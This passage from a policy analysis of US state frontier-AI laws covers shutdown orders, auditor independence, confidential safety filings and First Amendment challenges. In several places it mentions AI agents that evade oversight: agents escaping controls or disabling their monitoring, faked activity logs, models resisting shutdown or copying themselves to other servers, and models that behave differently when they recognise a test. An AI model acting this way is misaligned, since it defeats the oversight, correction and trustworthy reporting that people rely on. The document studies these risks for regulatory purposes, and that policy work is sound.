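Under the surcharge, funding for CalCompute, the planned public cloud platform, would depend on how much developers spend on audits. If seven developers each paid $10 million a year for audits, a 10 percent surcharge would raise $7 million, enough for a modest research service but very little next to what frontier developers spend on computing. The surcharge could also be hard to pass. California's constitution treats many charges as taxes, which need a two-thirds vote in both houses. It exempts charges that cover the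 cost of regulating the payer or of providing it a specific benefit, but a research cloud for universities might not qualify for either exemption.

#### Emergency shutdowns

The developer would have the first responsibility for containing a dangerous model, and the state would step in only if the company couldn't or wouldn't act. According to UA.News, relaying a report by the Turkish agency Anadolu, the state could issue an order if there were compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control of the model. The order would take effect at once, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and lift the order when the danger passed. Cal OES would then investigate what happened.

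Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026) describes the so-called kill switch as a set of measures. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan reports that developers would plan with their cloud providers how to stop training, disable agents and restrict access to a model. Independent testers would regularly check that the model couldn't resist a shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers. The report also notes that a model already running on someone else's independent servers is hard to switch off.

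Such an order would probably not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI reportedly didn't know about it until it was over. The state could have used the power afterwards to keep OpenAI from restarting similar tests until it had fixed the environment. Fifteen attorneys general could only request this by letter. A rule requiring developers to monitor their agents closely would have been more useful during the attack.

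Shutting down a model by mistake could also do harm, since hospitals, banks and public agencies may rely on it. The state would have to decide within hours whether the evidence was compelling, probably using logs that the developer had selected. Court review offers some protection, but a judge would have even less time to study the same technical evidence.

#### Limits on automated AI research

The report would also let the state limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Some experts think this could make AI systems more dangerous by moving development faster than people can check it. The state would first have to define what counts as self-improvement, because a model can help develop AI in ways that range from suggesting a line of code to an engineer to planning and running hundreds of experiments by itself.

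An easier first step is to require developers to disclose how much computing power they use for automated research, because an auditor could check the figure against the company's records. But the figure measures only the amount of computation, and a small experiment that finds a much better way to train models could matter more than a large one that finds nothing.

#### From the report to a bill

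On November 23, Newsom said that his administration had drafted the legislation and asked lawmakers to approve it within 30 days (Saxena, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*). If lawmakers didn't, he expected the next administration to pass something similar, but "five, six months later" (KALW, *Newsom lays out some goals for last six weeks in office*, 2026).

By December 1 four lawmakers, whom Newsom didn't name, had drafted bills that drew on the report. CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026) identifies two related proposals, one by Senator Josh Becker to pace AI development and one by Senator Jerry McNerney for safety standards and mandatory evaluations. Members of the new legislature can introduce the bills no earlier than December 7, when they take office. Newsom planned another executive order that week so that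 agencies could start preparing. An executive order can direct state agencies, but it can't make a developer admit an auditor, and it can't give the state power to shut down a model.

Newsom would prefer a special session, because laws passed in a regular session normally don't take effect until the following January. Only the governor can call one, and CalMatters thinks Becerra is more likely than Newsom to do so. Becerra called the report "a starting point that I will build on" and promised to put independent verification and "real shutdown authority" into law. Anthropic has welcomed the report's attention to independent evaluation. In these statements, neither Becerra nor Anthropic commits to the harder details, such as who chooses the auditor.

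### Auditors' independence

An auditor that criticizes a developer may lose its next contract. Rif Saurous of METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face attack, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the labs so that the labs keep working with them.

This pressure comes from the need for access as well as from money. METR said in 2025 that it had taken no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it had accepted free access to models and computing credits. Even an evaluator that takes no fee needs the developer's permission to study an unreleased model. If a lab stops cooperating, the evaluator loses access to that lab's unreleased models and much of what makes its staff useful to other clients.

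Outside evaluators sometimes publish unwelcome findings, as METR did about the faked activity logs at OpenAI. But METR investigated after an attack was already public, when OpenAI would have looked bad for refusing access. An auditor has less protection in a routine audit that nobody outside the company is waiting for.

California's proposals could create new conflicts of interest. When Newsom signed the September order, his office said the state was considering having independent third parties write frontier companies' safety plans (Governor of California's *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight* (2026)). An organization that wrote a plan would be a poor judge of whether it was adequate. Placing auditors inside labs creates a similar problem. They would see more of the company's work than a visitor could, but they would spend every day with the people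 whose mistakes they have to report.

The November report suggests that officials could assign auditors to companies. The Indian state of Gujarat tried this after its pollution audits had failed. Under the usual system, industrial plants chose and paid private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan studied 473 plants in a two-year experiment. Auditors working under the usual system reported that 7 percent of plants broke the limit for particulate pollution, but independent teams measuring the same pollutant for the researchers found that 59 percent did.

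To change the auditors' incentives at about half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent independent technical staff to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accurate reports. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants they audited cut their pollution. Gujarat adopted random assignment in 2015.

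The experiment supports the report's suggestion, but it tested the changes together, so it doesn't show how much assignment would achieve without central payment or repeat measurements. California's proposals only suggest considering assignment, and a company could still pressure an assigned auditor that it pays directly. Pollution measurements are also much easier to repeat than AI evaluations. A second team can put an instrument in the same chimney and compare the numbers, whereas two competent AI evaluators can choose different tests and honestly reach different conclusions.

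### The supply of auditors

Gujarat could also draw on many auditors, but few organizations have tested frontier models for catastrophic risks, and they recruit from the same small group of researchers as the labs and the British AI Security Institute. If California approved three IVOs to cover seven large developers, a company would soon know all of them. Random assignment would still stop it from picking the most lenient auditor, but the threat of losing a license would be weaker. Revoking one of three licenses would leave two or three developers without an auditor, so officials might tolerate work they would otherwise reject.

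Continuous oversight through training, development and deployment would take far more people than a yearly visit. Teams of ten at each of seven developers would need 70 qualified auditors, equal to a large share of the technical staff that the British institute had managed to gather by 2025. At $320,000 each, the bottom of Anthropic's salary range for similar work, they would cost $22.4 million a year, or $3.2 million per developer. The companies could easily afford that, but higher pay wouldn't quickly increase the number of people who know how to test a frontier model.

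Strict independence rules would shrink the supply of auditors further, much as conflict-of-interest rules do for state offices. Keeping former lab employees away from their old company for a year or two would be sensible, but it would leave fewer people for each audit. Accounting firms could provide staff who know how to check records and follow a procedure. That would be enough for some tasks, such as confirming that a company ran the tests it promised in its framework, but not for judging whether those tests could detect a dangerous capability.

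A state could begin with a narrower audit and expand it as more people gain experience. Illinois's audits do not start until 2028, which gives organizations some time to hire and train staff. But an early, shallow audit could become the accepted standard, and companies could cite a clean result as evidence of safety in areas the auditor never examined.

### Judging an audit

A state that uses outside auditors needs fewer engineers, but it still needs some. The Government Operations Agency has to decide which applicants have enough expertise to be IVOs. Under the November proposals, it would also have to recognize when a licensed IVO no longer has that expertise. A lawyer can check whether an applicant has a conflict of interest, but choosing between two proposed methods of testing takes technical knowledge.

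Officials also need technical knowledge to interpret an audit's results. Suppose an auditor runs a model 100 times and reports that it never tried to disable its monitoring. If the model does this once in every 1,000 runs, a test of that size would miss the behavior about 90 percent of the time. The auditor would need roughly 3,000 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. An official who reads only the conclusion would think the model was safe and would not know to ask for more runs.

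They would also ask whether the auditor tested the version the company uses, with the same tools, and how hard the auditor tried to bring out hidden abilities. Some models behave differently when they recognize a test, so even many clean runs can be misleading.

Four state engineers could do a lot of the work of reviewing outside audits, which is a much smaller job than testing every model themselves. If seven developers each had one audit a year, the team could spend almost seven person-months on each audit. They could read the auditor's methods, question its staff and, if the law gave them access, ask for the underlying data.

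They could also repeat a few tests, as the independent technical staff did in Gujarat. For an unreleased model, they would need the developer to provide the same version under the same conditions. Or the state could have a second IVO repeat part of the first IVO's work without seeing the results. If the two disagreed, the engineers would have to work out which test was better. An auditor that expects some of its work to be checked also has a reason to do all of it carefully.

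## Confidentiality of the safety information that states hold

To judge a frontier developer, a regulator needs to know what the developer's models can do and where its defenses are weak. Thieves, terrorists and competitors want the same information. If Cal OES holds a description of how an agent switched off its monitoring, a journalist can request it under California's public records law and a hacker can try to steal it. California, New York and Illinois all exempt the most sensitive filings from public records requests, which makes it hard for outsiders to check what the agencies do with those filings.

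### The rules for each type of document

The table compares the rules in the version of SB 53 that the California Legislature passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). Most Illinois filings go to the state's emergency management agency. The last row uses the states' general laws because none of the three acts has its own rules for subpoenaed records.

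| Document | Who may see it | What the developer may hold back | Exempt from public records law? | With whom the state may share it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Everyone | Trade secrets, security details and a few other categories | No, it is already public | Anyone |
| Summary of risks from internal use | Authorized staff; California and Illinois also require a specific need to know | No redaction rule, but the developer writes the summary | Yes | New York: other governmental entities. California and Illinois: the acts don't say |
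| Incident report | California: Cal OES. New York: DIGIT. Illinois: the emergency agency and the AG | No redaction rule, but a short statement is enough | Yes | New York: other governmental entities. California and Illinois: legislature, governor, federal government, state agencies |
| Whistleblower report to the state | California: the AG. Illinois: the emergency agency or the AG. New York: its act has no rule | Nothing, since an employee writes it | California: yes. Illinois: probably. New York: only under general exemptions | California: same as incident reports. The other two acts don't say |
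| Audit report | Illinois: everyone, with redactions. The other two acts require no audit | Same categories as the framework | Illinois: yes, for any unredacted copy the state holds | The act doesn't say |
| Subpoenaed record | The investigators | Nothing automatically, but the company can object in court | Usually, while an investigation is open | Often other agencies that agree to keep it confidential |

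#### Redactions

A developer may redact a published document where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years. None of the three acts gives officials the right to read the full text. An attorney general who suspects that a company has redacted an embarrassing test result by calling it a trade secret would probably have to subpoena the full text.

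The June 2025 version of New York's bill avoided this problem by giving the attorney general access to the unredacted safety plan, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. It also required developers to record their tests and results and, where reasonably possible, keep them, according to Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*. The March 2026 rewrite dropped both provisions. A company must still keep whatever it redacts, but the act doesn't expressly require it to keep the test data behind its conclusions, which an investigator might want two years later.

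Developers have some reason to limit their redactions. ZwillGen's *California SB 53 and Other Developing AI Legislation* (2025), a law firm's advice to companies, warns against redacting so much that the disclosure stops being useful. A document with unnecessary redactions arguably doesn't comply with SB 53, so the attorney general could seek a penalty.

Illinois gives auditors much more access than it gives state officials. An auditor may see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted documents, but the developer can require the auditor to work on its premises and forbid copying or note-taking. Lawmakers added protocols for proprietary information after Anthropic, the state emergency agency and others raised concerns, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*.

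The developer then publishes a redacted version of the auditor's report and sends that version to the state. Officials who ask for access to the report also get it with redactions. The act nevertheless exempts unredacted audit reports in the state's possession from public records law, perhaps because lawmakers expected the attorney general to subpoena some. The developer must keep the unredacted report for as long as the model is in use, plus five years.

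#### Gaps in the exemptions

Two of the exemptions seem to contain drafting mistakes. New York's exemption for internal risk summaries refers to section 1421 of the act, but the duty to send them is in section 1422. Illinois exempts employee reports made "under Section 30", but in an earlier text of the bill, the whistleblower rules are in section 20 and section 30 covers how the act relates to other laws. If the final law has the same numbering, someone requesting a whistleblower's report could argue that the exemption doesn't cover it.

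A court would probably read both clauses as the legislatures intended. The states' general exemptions for trade secrets and investigations would also protect much of the material. But a whistleblower deciding whether to come forward would want more certainty.

#### Sharing

Cal OES and California's Attorney General must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security before they share an incident report or a whistleblower report. Internal risk summaries aren't on the list of documents they may share, and Cal OES must restrict access to those summaries to people with a specific need to know. It is unclear whether that includes the Attorney General's lawyers, who would have to prove in court that a summary was misleading.

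Sharing between states is harder. The phrase "appropriate state agencies" in California's law most naturally means Californian agencies, and Illinois uses almost the same words. New York's "other governmental entities" could include another state's regulator. New York exempts the information it shares from its own public records law, but it can't exempt a copy held in California from California's. SB 53's exemption covers reports submitted to Cal OES, so a report that came from New York might need a different exemption.

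The states could make it easier to share safety information with each other by adopting matching exemptions and a confidentiality agreement. Until they do, three offices may each receive much the same summary from the same company and have no easy way to discuss it with each other.

Subpoenaed records have stronger protection in one respect, because a California official who improperly discloses a company's confidential business information from them commits a misdemeanor. That protection weakens if the case goes to court, where California's rules make filed evidence public by default and allow a judge to seal it only if an overriding interest outweighs the public's right to see it. The state's suit against OpenAI could therefore make public the kind of logs that Cal OES would keep secret. OpenAI disputes the claim that it withheld records.

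### Arguments for and against secrecy

The California legislature justified its exemptions by finding that the reports may contain information that could "threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident". This is plausible, because an account of how an agent escaped a sandbox could help someone repeat the attack before other companies have fixed the same flaw. Companies would also put less in their reports if they expected them to be published.

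States also have a constitutional reason to keep this information secret. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets a company submits to the government can be property, and that the government may owe compensation if it discloses them after promising confidentiality. A federal appeals court applied similar reasoning to a state in *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), when it struck down a Massachusetts law that let officials publish cigarette ingredients. xAI has made a trade-secret claim against AB 2013, a California law on training data.

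Because this information is confidential, outsiders can't tell whether Cal OES is doing its job. Cal OES decided that the Hugging Face attack wasn't reportable. Nobody outside government can see whether other developers interpret the definition the same way, or whether Cal OES asked any of them a follow-up question. Researchers can't look for failures that recur across companies. Legislators can see a report if Cal OES chooses to send it, and a committee could issue a subpoena, but it would first have to suspect a problem.

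The annual reports will help only a little. New York's first is due in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029. Like California, both states require anonymized figures on incidents, but they also let the agency include anything else it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models. The agency could therefore explain a technical failure in some detail, but readers still wouldn't learn which company was responsible, so customers couldn't avoid it and other states wouldn't know whom to question.

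Confidentiality can hide both a company's problems and its regulator's slow response to them, as it did with Silicon Valley Bank. After the bank collapsed in March 2023, the Federal Reserve published examination records that it normally keeps confidential. They showed that the bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks, and that supervisors had been too slow to make it fix them.

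SB 53's confidentiality is also in some tension with the advice the bill was based on. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written by the expert group that Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047, recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which independent people check companies' safety claims. A confidential summary provides little verification if its only readers are a couple of Cal OES officials who can't test the model.

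The case for secrecy is much stronger for technical details than for a company's name. California's Department of Motor Vehicles publishes collision reports that name the companies testing self-driving cars. Publishing a hacking report is riskier because it reveals more about how to repeat the incident. But a state could name the developer and the type of incident soon after a report, and publish the technical account once companies have fixed the flaw. Security researchers often give software makers a fixed period, commonly 90 days, to fix a flaw before publishing the details.

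### Can states keep the material safe?

Hackers have broken into state agencies many times, including some that now handle frontier AI. The Illinois attorney general's office will receive reports of critical safety incidents under the new law. In April 2021 a ransomware group attacked the office and stole files, two months after the state's auditor general had criticized its cybersecurity controls.

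In December 2022, the LockBit ransomware group claimed to have stolen 76 gigabytes of data from California's Department of Finance. The California Cybersecurity Integration Center, which now hosts SB 53's reporting portal, helped respond. In 2012, thieves stole about 3.8 million Social Security numbers from South Carolina's revenue department after an employee opened a malicious email. The state learned of the theft from the Secret Service.

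States also leak data by accident. In June 2022 the California Department of Justice, which now receives whistleblower reports under SB 53, launched an online firearms dashboard that exposed the personal details of about 192,000 people who had applied for concealed-carry permits. An outside investigation found that the release was unintentional and blamed a lack of training and oversight.

Audits suggest these weren't isolated lapses. In 2015 California's State Auditor surveyed 77 state entities about their security, and 73 said they did not fully comply with the state's standards. In 2022 the auditor found that the Department of Technology, which oversees security across many agencies, still had no overall assessment of their security.

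This record is bad, but the AI filings that states hold today are in less danger than it suggests. Most of these breaches involved large databases on ordinary networks that many employees used. Cal OES should receive only a few dozen risk summaries a year, and it could keep them on a computer with no internet connection. The summaries don't contain model weights and probably don't contain working attack methods. The developers' own systems aren't a safe baseline either, given how often OpenAI's agents have escaped its controls.

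The risk would grow if states began collecting agent logs or, as California's November report proposes, unredacted audit findings. Foreign intelligence services would have reason to steal a file describing the weak points of every major developer, and each additional state that held a copy would give attackers another target.

Officials could reduce that risk by reading the most sensitive material at the developer's offices, much as Illinois's auditors may have to. But then they couldn't easily return to it or show it to another expert, and the developer would know what they had looked at. The state might do better to keep copies of the evidence it needs for enforcement and read the rest on site.

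### Two federal models

Since 2002, companies have been able to give the Department of Homeland Security information about weaknesses in power grids, pipelines and other critical infrastructure under a program that protects it from disclosure. Neither federal nor state public records laws can force its release. Only trained people with a need to know, including state employees, may see it. A federal official who leaks it can go to prison for up to a year.

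The program's serious drawback for a state regulator is that the government can't use information submitted in good faith directly in a civil lawsuit without the company's written consent. A state attorney general could learn of a dangerous weakness through the program and still be unable to use the document in court. States also can't protect their own records from disclosure by submitting them to the program. In 2009 a California appeals court ordered Santa Clara County to release mapping data it had submitted, because the law protects what a local government receives from federal officials, not its own records.

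Bank examiners have much broader access, but neither they nor the bank may normally publish the examiners' findings. Federal law also lets a bank show supervisors documents protected by attorney-client privilege without losing the privilege against anyone else. SB 53 has no such provision, so a developer's lawyers have a reason to withhold frank internal analysis from the state.

New York banking law protects DFS's examination reports even from subpoenas, but the superintendent can publish them if that serves justice and the public. After Signature Bank failed, DFS published a review of its own supervision. The RAISE Act gives DFS's AI office much of the secrecy that bank supervisors have, but little of the access that justifies it.

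### Classified information

State officials can't demand classified information, even when it concerns a company they regulate. They can get security clearances through the Department of Homeland Security, normally up to the "secret" level, but a clearance doesn't entitle anyone to see a particular document. The federal agency that controls the document decides who needs to know its contents.

Confidentiality matters most for tests related to weapons. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the US nuclear arsenal, has tested Anthropic's models since 2024 to see whether they reveal sensitive nuclear information. Much of what makes an answer dangerous is secret, so the developer may not be free to tell a state which questions the testers asked or how the model answered. A state official could read that a model had passed without being able to judge how hard the test was.

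Government work creates another gap. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from lawful federal activity, and the law doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. If a contract forbids a company to disclose how the military uses a model, the company could argue that it can't report an incident involving that use. It's hard to predict how often this will happen, partly because the contracts may be secret.

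A subpoena to the company might not solve the problem. In 2006 New Jersey's attorney general subpoenaed telephone companies to find out whether they had given customers' call records to the National Security Agency, and the federal government sued to stop her. Congress then barred states from investigating whether communications companies had helped the intelligence agencies, and in 2009 a federal judge blocked the investigations by New Jersey and several other states. The ban also covers providers of remote computing services, so it could already apply to some of Google's and Microsoft's work for intelligence agencies.

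## First Amendment challenges to state AI laws

SB 53 and the RAISE Act let developers file some safety information confidentially but require them to publish the rest. The publication requirement raises a constitutional question because the First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech, including speech by companies. States chose disclosure partly because it is milder than telling companies how to build AI. But disclosure rules are easier to challenge under the First Amendment than direct safety rules, such as a requirement to test models, which regulate what a company does rather than what it says.

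### The three tests

Much depends on how strictly a court reviews the law. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three standards:

- Strict scrutiny is the default when a law dictates what someone must say. The state has to show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws pass.
- Intermediate scrutiny applies to commercial speech, such as advertising. Under *Central Hudson* (1980), the state needs a substantial interest, and the law must directly advance it without being more extensive than necessary.
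- The *Zauderer* test, from a 1985 case, is the most lenient. A state can make a business disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information if the requirement is reasonably related to a substantial interest and isn't unjustified or unduly burdensome.

Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, advertised that clients who lost their cases would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio require such ads to disclose those possible costs. Some judges would limit the ruling to correcting misleading advertising like his, but courts have also used it to uphold warnings about cigarettes and labels showing where meat comes from.

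The test became harder to satisfy in 2018, when the Supreme Court refused to apply it to notices that California required in crisis pregnancy centers, because abortion was too controversial. Companies have since argued that scientific disputes count as controversy too. Sokhansanj and Arnold note that courts have struck down warnings about the cancer risks of two chemicals, acrylamide and glyphosate, on that ground. A law that made developers label their models a threat to humanity would probably be struck down for the same reason, but none of the three frontier laws requires such a label.

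### What the Ninth Circuit lets California require

A California law required large social media companies to report regularly to the attorney general on how they defined and moderated categories of content such as hate speech and misinformation. A lower court upheld the law under *Zauderer*. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, instead found that the reports were not commercial speech and applied strict scrutiny. The reports made companies take positions on what the court called "intensely debated and politically fraught topics". The court suggested that California could still require companies to disclose their existing moderation policies. The state settled in February 2025, agreeing not to enforce the disputed provisions and to pay about $345,000 of X's legal fees.

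In another 2024 case, *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the Ninth Circuit blocked a requirement that online companies report on how their products might expose children to harmful content and how they would reduce the risk. The court held that the First Amendment applied even though the companies would have given these reports to the attorney general in confidence.

The most relevant ruling for frontier AI came on November 9, 2026, in *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, a case about climate disclosures. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), the court let California require large companies to publish the emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy, because these are facts that investors can use. It applied strict scrutiny to the requirement to report suppliers' and customers' emissions, because disclosures about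 other companies' conduct are not commercial speech. The court held that this requirement was likely unconstitutional, partly because a company would have to rely on estimates or other people's data, which might not be accurate enough to justify the burden.

The court also rejected mandatory reports on the financial risks of climate change. To write them, companies would have to predict future laws and lawsuits and judge how climate change should affect their strategy. The court said California could instead have sought voluntary disclosures or reduced emissions by regulating them directly.

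*Sanchez* was a preliminary ruling, so the state can still try to prove its case at trial. The judges split two to one, according to The National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026). Judge Bennett, dissenting in part, would have blocked even the requirement that companies report their own emissions. He argued that information doesn't become commercial speech just because investors might find it useful. Any request for rehearing was due by November 23 unless the court extended the deadline, and it is unclear whether anyone filed one.

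### xAI's suit over training data

The first major test of an AI disclosure law is *xAI v. Bonta*, which xAI filed in federal court on December 29, 2025. It challenges AB 2013, a California law that requires generative AI developers to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data. The summary must cover twelve topics, including the sources of the data, its approximate size, and whether it contains copyrighted or personal information. According to Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic posted their summaries without suing.

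xAI posted a limited summary the day after it sued, then asked the court to block the law while the case continued. Judge Jesus Bernal refused on March 4, 2026. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) describes the company's three claims.

xAI's first claim was that AB 2013 would take its property by making it reveal trade secrets without compensation. A trade secret can be property under *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, but a company still has to show that it has one. Bernal found xAI's account too general. The company admitted that AI companies' datasets overlap, and it didn't allege that its own were unique, unusually large or cleaned in a distinctive way. xAI could later submit more specific evidence, which it would presumably ask the court to keep sealed.

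On the First Amendment claim, Bernal found that the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people choose between AI models. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), which reproduces much of the decision, includes his example of a consumer who wants to know whether a model was trained on certain medical data. Bernal rejected xAI's argument that California was trying to influence what its models say. xAI had cited a passage about biased data in a legislative analysis, but the passage came from a labor federation that supported the bill.

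Bernal thought the summaries might qualify as factual and uncontroversial, but he applied intermediate scrutiny rather than the *Zauderer* test because the case had little to do with misleading advertising. The state prevailed at this stage, but he left open whether the state needed all the information it requested, and he saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win.

Finally, xAI claimed that the law is too vague to follow. Bernal was unpersuaded, partly because xAI used the word "dataset" throughout its own complaint while objecting that the law did not define it.

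xAI appealed. In a brief supporting California, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), the nonprofit that later sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, compared the summaries to an ingredient label and urged the court to use *Zauderer*. The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on November 18. The judges appeared skeptical of xAI's position and cited the court's recent rulings on climate and drug-price disclosures, as Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reported. The court had not published a decision by November 28, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*.

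*Sanchez* probably helps California in this appeal, because most of the twelve topics concern facts that the developer already knows about its own product. xAI could compare the sources of its data to the supplier emissions, but choosing datasets is the company's own conduct, even if other people created those datasets.

Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad First Amendment ruling for xAI could threaten the disclosure requirements in SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. A win on trade secrets or vagueness would probably threaten fewer laws, and a narrow ruling could leave most AI laws unaffected.

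### Deepfakes, model output and weights

In *Kohls v. Bonta*, Christopher Kohls challenged AB 2839, a California law that restricted deceptive election content and required labels on parody. California passed the law after Kohls made a parody campaign video with an AI-generated imitation of Kamala Harris's voice. The required label would have filled the video's screen. Judge John Mendez blocked most of the law in October 2024 and struck it down in August 2025, holding that the state could answer false political claims with accurate information instead of punishing the speaker. He also struck down a companion law, AB 2655, which required large platforms to remove or label election deepfakes. He found that it conflicted with the federal statute that protects platforms from liability for users' posts.

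The case established that a person doesn't lose First Amendment protection by making a video with AI. The court didn't need to decide whether a model's output is speech when no person has written or even read it.

The best argument that a model's output is speech starts with the developer's choices. *California's new chatbot law has a free speech problem*, from the free speech group FIRE, argues that developers express themselves when they select training data, fine-tune a model or write its standing instructions. Users also have a right to receive information, and a state that could censor answers because no human wrote them would have great power over what people read.

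The argument against First Amendment protection is that a developer often doesn't know what a model will output, and can't be expressing a message it never chose. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida mother sued a chatbot company after her son's suicide. In May 2025 the judge refused to dismiss the case and said she wasn't prepared, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech. The parties later settled, so no appeals court resolved the question. The argument against protection is even stronger when an AI agent uses a stolen password to enter a server, because the agent communicates with the server only in the technical sense that a burglar communicates with an alarm by typing in its code.

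Model weights are harder to classify as speech than source code is. Federal appeals courts have held that source code is speech because programmers use it to explain ideas to each other. Nobody can read a model's billions of weights that way, although researchers publish and study them. Even if weights count as speech, a state could probably regulate what they do. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court treated a program for copying DVDs as speech but upheld a ban on distributing it, because the ban targeted the program's function. A rule that requires developers to secure weights against theft should therefore be more likely to survive a challenge than one that forbids researchers to publish them.

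### The Colorado suit

xAI made the broader claim about models in its second suit. On April 9, 2026, it challenged Colorado's SB 24-205, which required developers and users of high-risk AI systems to guard against discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending. LexisNexis' *Trump Administration's Challenge to CO's AI Law & More* (2026) reports that xAI described an AI model as a form of expression protected by the First Amendment. If a court agreed, a requirement to change a model so that it discriminates less could resemble an order to rewrite a book.

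The Justice Department joined the case on April 24, the first time the federal government had directly joined a lawsuit against a state AI law, according to PPC Land's *U.S. joins xAI's fight against Colorado's AI bias law* (2026). A December 2025 executive order had created a task force for such challenges. The Justice Department argued that Colorado's law violated the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection because it made companies prevent unintentional differences in outcomes between groups, such as races or sexes, while exempting some discrimination meant to increase diversity. The department also argued that the law distorted models' outputs, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Joins Musk's xAI Suit Against Colorado AI Discrimination Law* (2026).

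Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, joined xAI and the federal government in asking the court to suspend its deadlines. On April 27, Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung ordered the state not to enforce the law until the court had ruled on xAI's planned request for a preliminary injunction. The order also protected companies from investigation or penalties for violations occurring up to 14 days after that ruling (Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026)). Chung did not decide whether the law was constitutional.

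Colorado later replaced the statute, apparently before any court ruled on xAI's constitutional claims. The suit therefore set no precedent on whether a model is speech, although it delayed enforcement within three weeks of xAI filing it. It is unclear whether the parties have formally ended the case. Courts normally treat a challenge to a repealed law as moot, so xAI would need to show that its objections also apply to the replacement.

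### Applying the tests to frontier safety laws

No developer appears to have sued over SB 53, the RAISE Act or Illinois's SB 315. Even xAI, which has challenged two other state AI laws, published a frontier safety framework on December 30, 2025, two days before SB 53 took effect. The laws mostly require what large developers already do, so suing would lose them public goodwill and bring little practical benefit. Developers could have more reason to sue if states add stricter duties or if the Ninth Circuit rules broadly for xAI.

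#### Published frameworks

A developer's best argument against having to publish a framework is that the framework resembles the climate-risk reports in *Sanchez*. SB 53 requires a company to explain how it decides whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe and what it would do in response. To do so, the company must predict uncertain harms and judge what risk is acceptable, using the state's definition of catastrophe. Whether frontier AI poses such a risk is politically contested. The company could also argue that a confidential filing would let officials check its safety practices without making it speak to the public.

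California's best reply is that the company writes its own standards and can say it considers catastrophe very unlikely. The framework describes how the company handles its own product, which helps a bank or hospital decide whether to rely on that product. The framework is closer to the existing moderation policies that the court in *X Corp.* suggested a state could require companies to disclose. A confidential filing would also be less effective, because outsiders like The Midas Project couldn't compare a developer's promises with its releases.

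Preventing mass casualties is surely a compelling interest, so even under strict scrutiny the main dispute would be whether publication is necessary. California would be in a strong position if it required companies only to describe their existing procedures. It would have more trouble defending the requirement to publish summaries of catastrophic risk assessments. These can include facts about a product, such as how many hacking tasks a model completed out of ten, but also the company's judgment that the remaining risk is acceptable.

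The ban on false statements is more likely to survive a First Amendment challenge. Misleading commercial speech gets no First Amendment protection, so the attorney general could still sue over a deceptive safety claim that a company made voluntarily. OpenAI could argue that some statements about its research are not commercial, but that would be difficult to argue about claims it uses to sell models.

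The RAISE Act has similar publication duties, but a federal challenge in New York would go to the Second Circuit, which doesn't have to follow the Ninth Circuit's rulings. In *National Electrical Manufacturers Association v. Sorrell* (2001), the Second Circuit used the *Zauderer* test to uphold Vermont's labels for products containing mercury, even though the labels weren't correcting a misleading advertisement. New York may therefore have an easier time than California defending nearly the same text.

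#### Confidential reports

Incident reporting requirements are probably among the safest provisions. A developer tells the state when an incident happened and briefly describes it, which is closer to reporting past emissions than predicting climate risk. The report also goes to a regulator. In the AB 2013 case, Bernal distinguished reports to the government from disclosures to the public, and strict scrutiny is the usual starting point for public disclosures unless they are commercial speech.

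The quarterly summaries of risk from internal use are more vulnerable. They require a company to assess future dangers, as did the confidential reports on harm to children that the Ninth Circuit blocked, and they concern models the company may never sell. California could answer that the law requires only a summary of assessments the company has already made. That would make the law easier to defend than one requiring a new opinion every three months, but the argument depends on leaving developers some control over what they assess.

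#### Audits

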